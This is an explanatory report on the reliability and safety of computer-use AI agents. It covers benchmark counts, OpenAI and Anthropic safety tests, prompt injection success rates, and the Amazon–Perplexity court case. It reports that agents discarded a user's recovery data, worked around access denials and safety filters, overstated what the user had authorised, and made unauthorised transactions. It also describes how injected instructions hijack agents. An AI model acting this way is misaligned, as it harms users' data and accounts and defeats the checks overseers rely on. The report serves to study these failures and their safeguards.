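In a third task, which was to put a spinning 3D logo on a slide, GPT-5.5 removed a way to recover the user's work. When LibreOffice became unstable, the agent repeatedly force-quit it with a command that closes every LibreOffice window, not just the one with the slide. LibreOffice then offered to recover the open document, but the agent chose to discard the recovery data and confirmed the choice when prompted again.

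*OSWorld 2.0* describes such cases but gives no overall failure rate for the eight checks. It reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 extracted hidden data from a program or web page in about 14% of their 216 combined runs, and it lists the ways they bypassed the visible interface. The table shows some of the details, as the number of runs out of 108 for each model.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
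|---|---|---|
| Extracted hidden data | 16 | 14 |
| Changed system settings | 6 | 35 |
| Forced a program to quit | 11 | 12 |
| Reused the login session to act outside the page | 7 | 5 |

These counts don't measure harm. Changing a setting on a virtual machine that will soon be reset hurts nobody, and forcing a frozen program to quit is sometimes the right thing to do. But the same habits are riskier in a real account. In the hotel task where GPT-5.5 found the site's internal API, it stopped before the page for personal details, as the user had asked. On a real site, though, using the API instead of the buttons could skip a page where the customer confirms the price.

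### OpenAI's computer-use safety test

In September 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal test of how often agents cause unintended consequences. Lower scores are better.

| Model | On its own | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

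Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's Codex, uses a second model to check certain risky commands and block those it classifies as unsafe. It prevented about four fifths of Sol's bad outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's, which were already rare.

OpenAI built and ran the test, and it sells the model that did best on it. It used the same simple harness for every model, without the protections its own customers normally get. But it acknowledges that the companies' built-in safeguards and screen-control tools differed. OpenAI also trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the test may resemble Astra's training more than Claude's. The fall from 22.0% to 2.4% between two OpenAI models is better evidence of progress than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1.

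The percentages don't apply to ordinary work either. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke mistakes, so everyday rates should be much lower. But even if Astra's rate were a hundred times lower, at 0.024%, a company that ran 10,000 jobs a day would have two or three bad outcomes daily.

A separate test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examines how agents respond to barriers, such as an error message denying access. Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of attempts, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without controls that would probably have stopped many of these workarounds. Still, it is hard to trust an agent with a company's files if it treats a denial of access as a technical problem to solve.

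Anthropic's models have a similar weakness. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the models' system card, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a task. In some cases it overstated what the user had authorised.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions on a page or in a file as if they came from the user. For example, an agent summarising an inbox might follow a request in a stranger's email to forward other messages. This can happen because the model receives both the user's request and the email as input and has to determine which to follow.

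Anthropic gives two reasons why browser agents are especially exposed to malicious instructions. Any page, embedded document or advertisement could contain them, and an agent that obeys them can do many things, including filling in forms and downloading files.

Early in 2026, these attacks often worked. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card of 5 February, reports that a single attempt against an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

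The number of attempts matters because an attacker can put the same text where many agents will read it. The attempts in this test were far from independent, because if each had a separate 17.8% chance of succeeding, the attacker would have reached 79% after only eight. Some situations must have been much harder to exploit than others.

Attack success rates have since fallen. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Gray Swan's results for two Claude models, and OpenAI reports them for its own models.

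| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |

OpenAI's figures come from 1,810 attacks on agents that wrote code, called tools or used a computer. The Claude figures may be based on a different selection of attacks or different safeguards, so comparisons within each company are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

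Anthropic also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the true attack success rate is zero. If the scenarios were independent, a model with a 2% failure rate would get through all 129 about once in 14 tries.

Researchers disagree about how serious the threat still is. Liao et al. (2026), in *RedTeamCUA*, found attack success rates of up to 50% in realistic settings. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* argues that high published rates come mostly from retired models and from the weakest model in each study. In its own test, which used ready-made attacks, none of 140 multi-step attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. An attacker who adapts to a particular model would probably do better, so this result doesn't contradict Gray Swan's.

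Lack of skill protected some older agents. In tests by Liao et al., agents tried to carry out the attacker's task in up to 92.5% of cases but often failed because they weren't capable enough. Such an agent becomes more dangerous as it gets better at using software, unless it also gets better at ignoring the attacker's instructions.

Developers combine training against attacks with safeguards outside the model. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker. On its own tests, which used similar attackers, the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% with Sol to 0.21% with Astra. OpenAI also runs classifiers that check the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop it. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An account owner should therefore limit what an agent could do if an attack succeeded.

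### Logins, bot checks and site rules

Even a safe agent has to log in, and many accounts require a code from the user's phone, so the user has to be present at least once. The user can avoid repeated logins by letting the agent work in a browser that is already logged in, but this gives the agent access to everything in the account.

Many websites also try to block automated visitors, but benchmarks avoid most of this problem. The copied websites in *OSWorld 2.0* have no bot checks, and the remaining web traffic goes through a residential proxy, which makes it appear to come from a home connection. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how often real sites would block an agent.

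A site can also forbid agents in its terms of use. Amazon took this position against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise such agents. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

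Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on Facebook's earlier case against a company called Power Ventures. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

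On 4 August, the appeals court overturned it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which depends on how the assistant works:

1. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity.
2. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for the next action.
3. The user's computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

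Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, whereas Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that submitted arguments to the court, calls this the right conclusion and says that people operate the assistant as a tool.

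On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). But the August ruling is only a judgement about who is likely to win, made before a full trial. It covers only the two anti-hacking laws, so a website can still sue over a breach of its terms. It also doesn't order Amazon to let agents in, so a site can keep trying to block them by technical means.

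The ruling may not protect agents that run on a company's own servers. Cooley warns that these carry a greater legal risk, because the company itself may be accessing the site. Some agents on sale work roughly this way, including one that Perplexity itself released in February, which operates a virtual computer for its users, according to Fortune (2026).

At work, the employer also decides whether staff can use a model. When OpenAI launched Astra, it turned off access by default for businesses on its Enterprise plan, so an administrator had to allow it first.

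### Confirmations, restricted accounts and undo

The simplest protection is for the agent to ask before it does anything serious. OpenAI gives Astra a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. To test the policy, OpenAI placed agents in workplace programs for email, messaging and sales. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records, but there was always a safe way to finish. The table shows how often each kind of bad outcome occurred.

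| Outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy worked best on transactions, perhaps because a purchase is easy to recognise. It had less effect on data leaks, and for Astra it had no measurable effect. An agent that doesn't realise a file contains a secret has no reason to ask before sharing it, as with the key on GitLab.

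Confirmations take the user's time and attention. By the earlier estimate, an agent as good as Claude Fable 5.1 saves about 25 minutes on a long desktop job. If each confirmation took a minute, including the time to remember what the agent was doing, ten would cut the saving to 15 minutes and 25 would eliminate it. A user who has approved dozens of harmless requests may also approve the next one without reading it. And an agent that asks its first question just after the user has gone to lunch may do nothing for an hour.

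A second model can make some of these decisions without interrupting anyone, as Auto-review does. But it can also stop legitimate work, and OpenAI warns that its safety checks sometimes do this. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the paused action, while a task run through the API stops.

Restricted accounts limit the damage even when the agent misjudges a situation. Tenten's guide for developers recommends that agents have read-only access by default and need separate permission to change, delete or send anything. It also recommends login credentials that soon expire and a record of every action. If an account can save an expense claim but not submit it, the agent can prepare the claim and leave a person to review and submit it. Submitting takes seconds, but the review takes longer. Someone also has to set up the permissions, which is worthwhile for a weekly job but probably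 not for a one-off. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent gets stuck halfway and the user has to step in.

Relying on undo is fastest when nothing goes wrong, because the agent can work without interruption. It suits documents and calendar entries, where the program can keep earlier versions, but it doesn't work for a leaked key or a completed payment. An email program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, but this helps only if someone looks at the message in that time. An agent can also destroy the means of undoing its own mistakes, as the discarded LibreOffice recovery data shows, so backups should be kept where the agent has no permission to delete them.

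### Is reliability or permission the bigger obstacle?

Agents that use a computer have been on sale for some time, but Fortune wrote in September 2026 that the idea was still not mainstream. That could be because the agents fail too often or because too few people and websites give them access.

The argument that unreliability limits agents more than a lack of permissions does rests mostly on long jobs, which agents still often fail. An agent that gets an expense claim wrong wouldn't do better with more permissions. The safety results also support this argument. With its confirmation policy switched off, Sol made an unauthorised transaction in 38% of the tests for such transactions, so a cautious employer had good reason to refuse access.

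Comet is the best evidence for the other side. Its assistant was already shopping on customers' behalf when Amazon went to court to remove it. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, which is a complaint about reliability, but the appeals court found the evidence for this weak. According to Jones Day, Perplexity said Amazon's real motive was to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising. If Perplexity is right, improving the agent wouldn't make Amazon more willing to allow it, because even a perfect agent wouldn't look at the adverts.

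Whether reliability or permission limits agents more probably depends on the job and on who has to give permission. Reliability is still the bigger limit for long jobs, but permission matters more for short ones, which the best models now do almost without error. Users and employers are likely to grant more permission as agents make fewer serious mistakes, but websites that earn money from human visitors may not.

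One test would be to see how quickly agents spread in short, routine jobs within a company's own software, where no outside website can block them. If they spread quickly there but not on shopping sites, that would suggest that websites' refusals are holding them back. If they spread slowly there too, companies' own doubts about reliability and safety would be the more likely cause.
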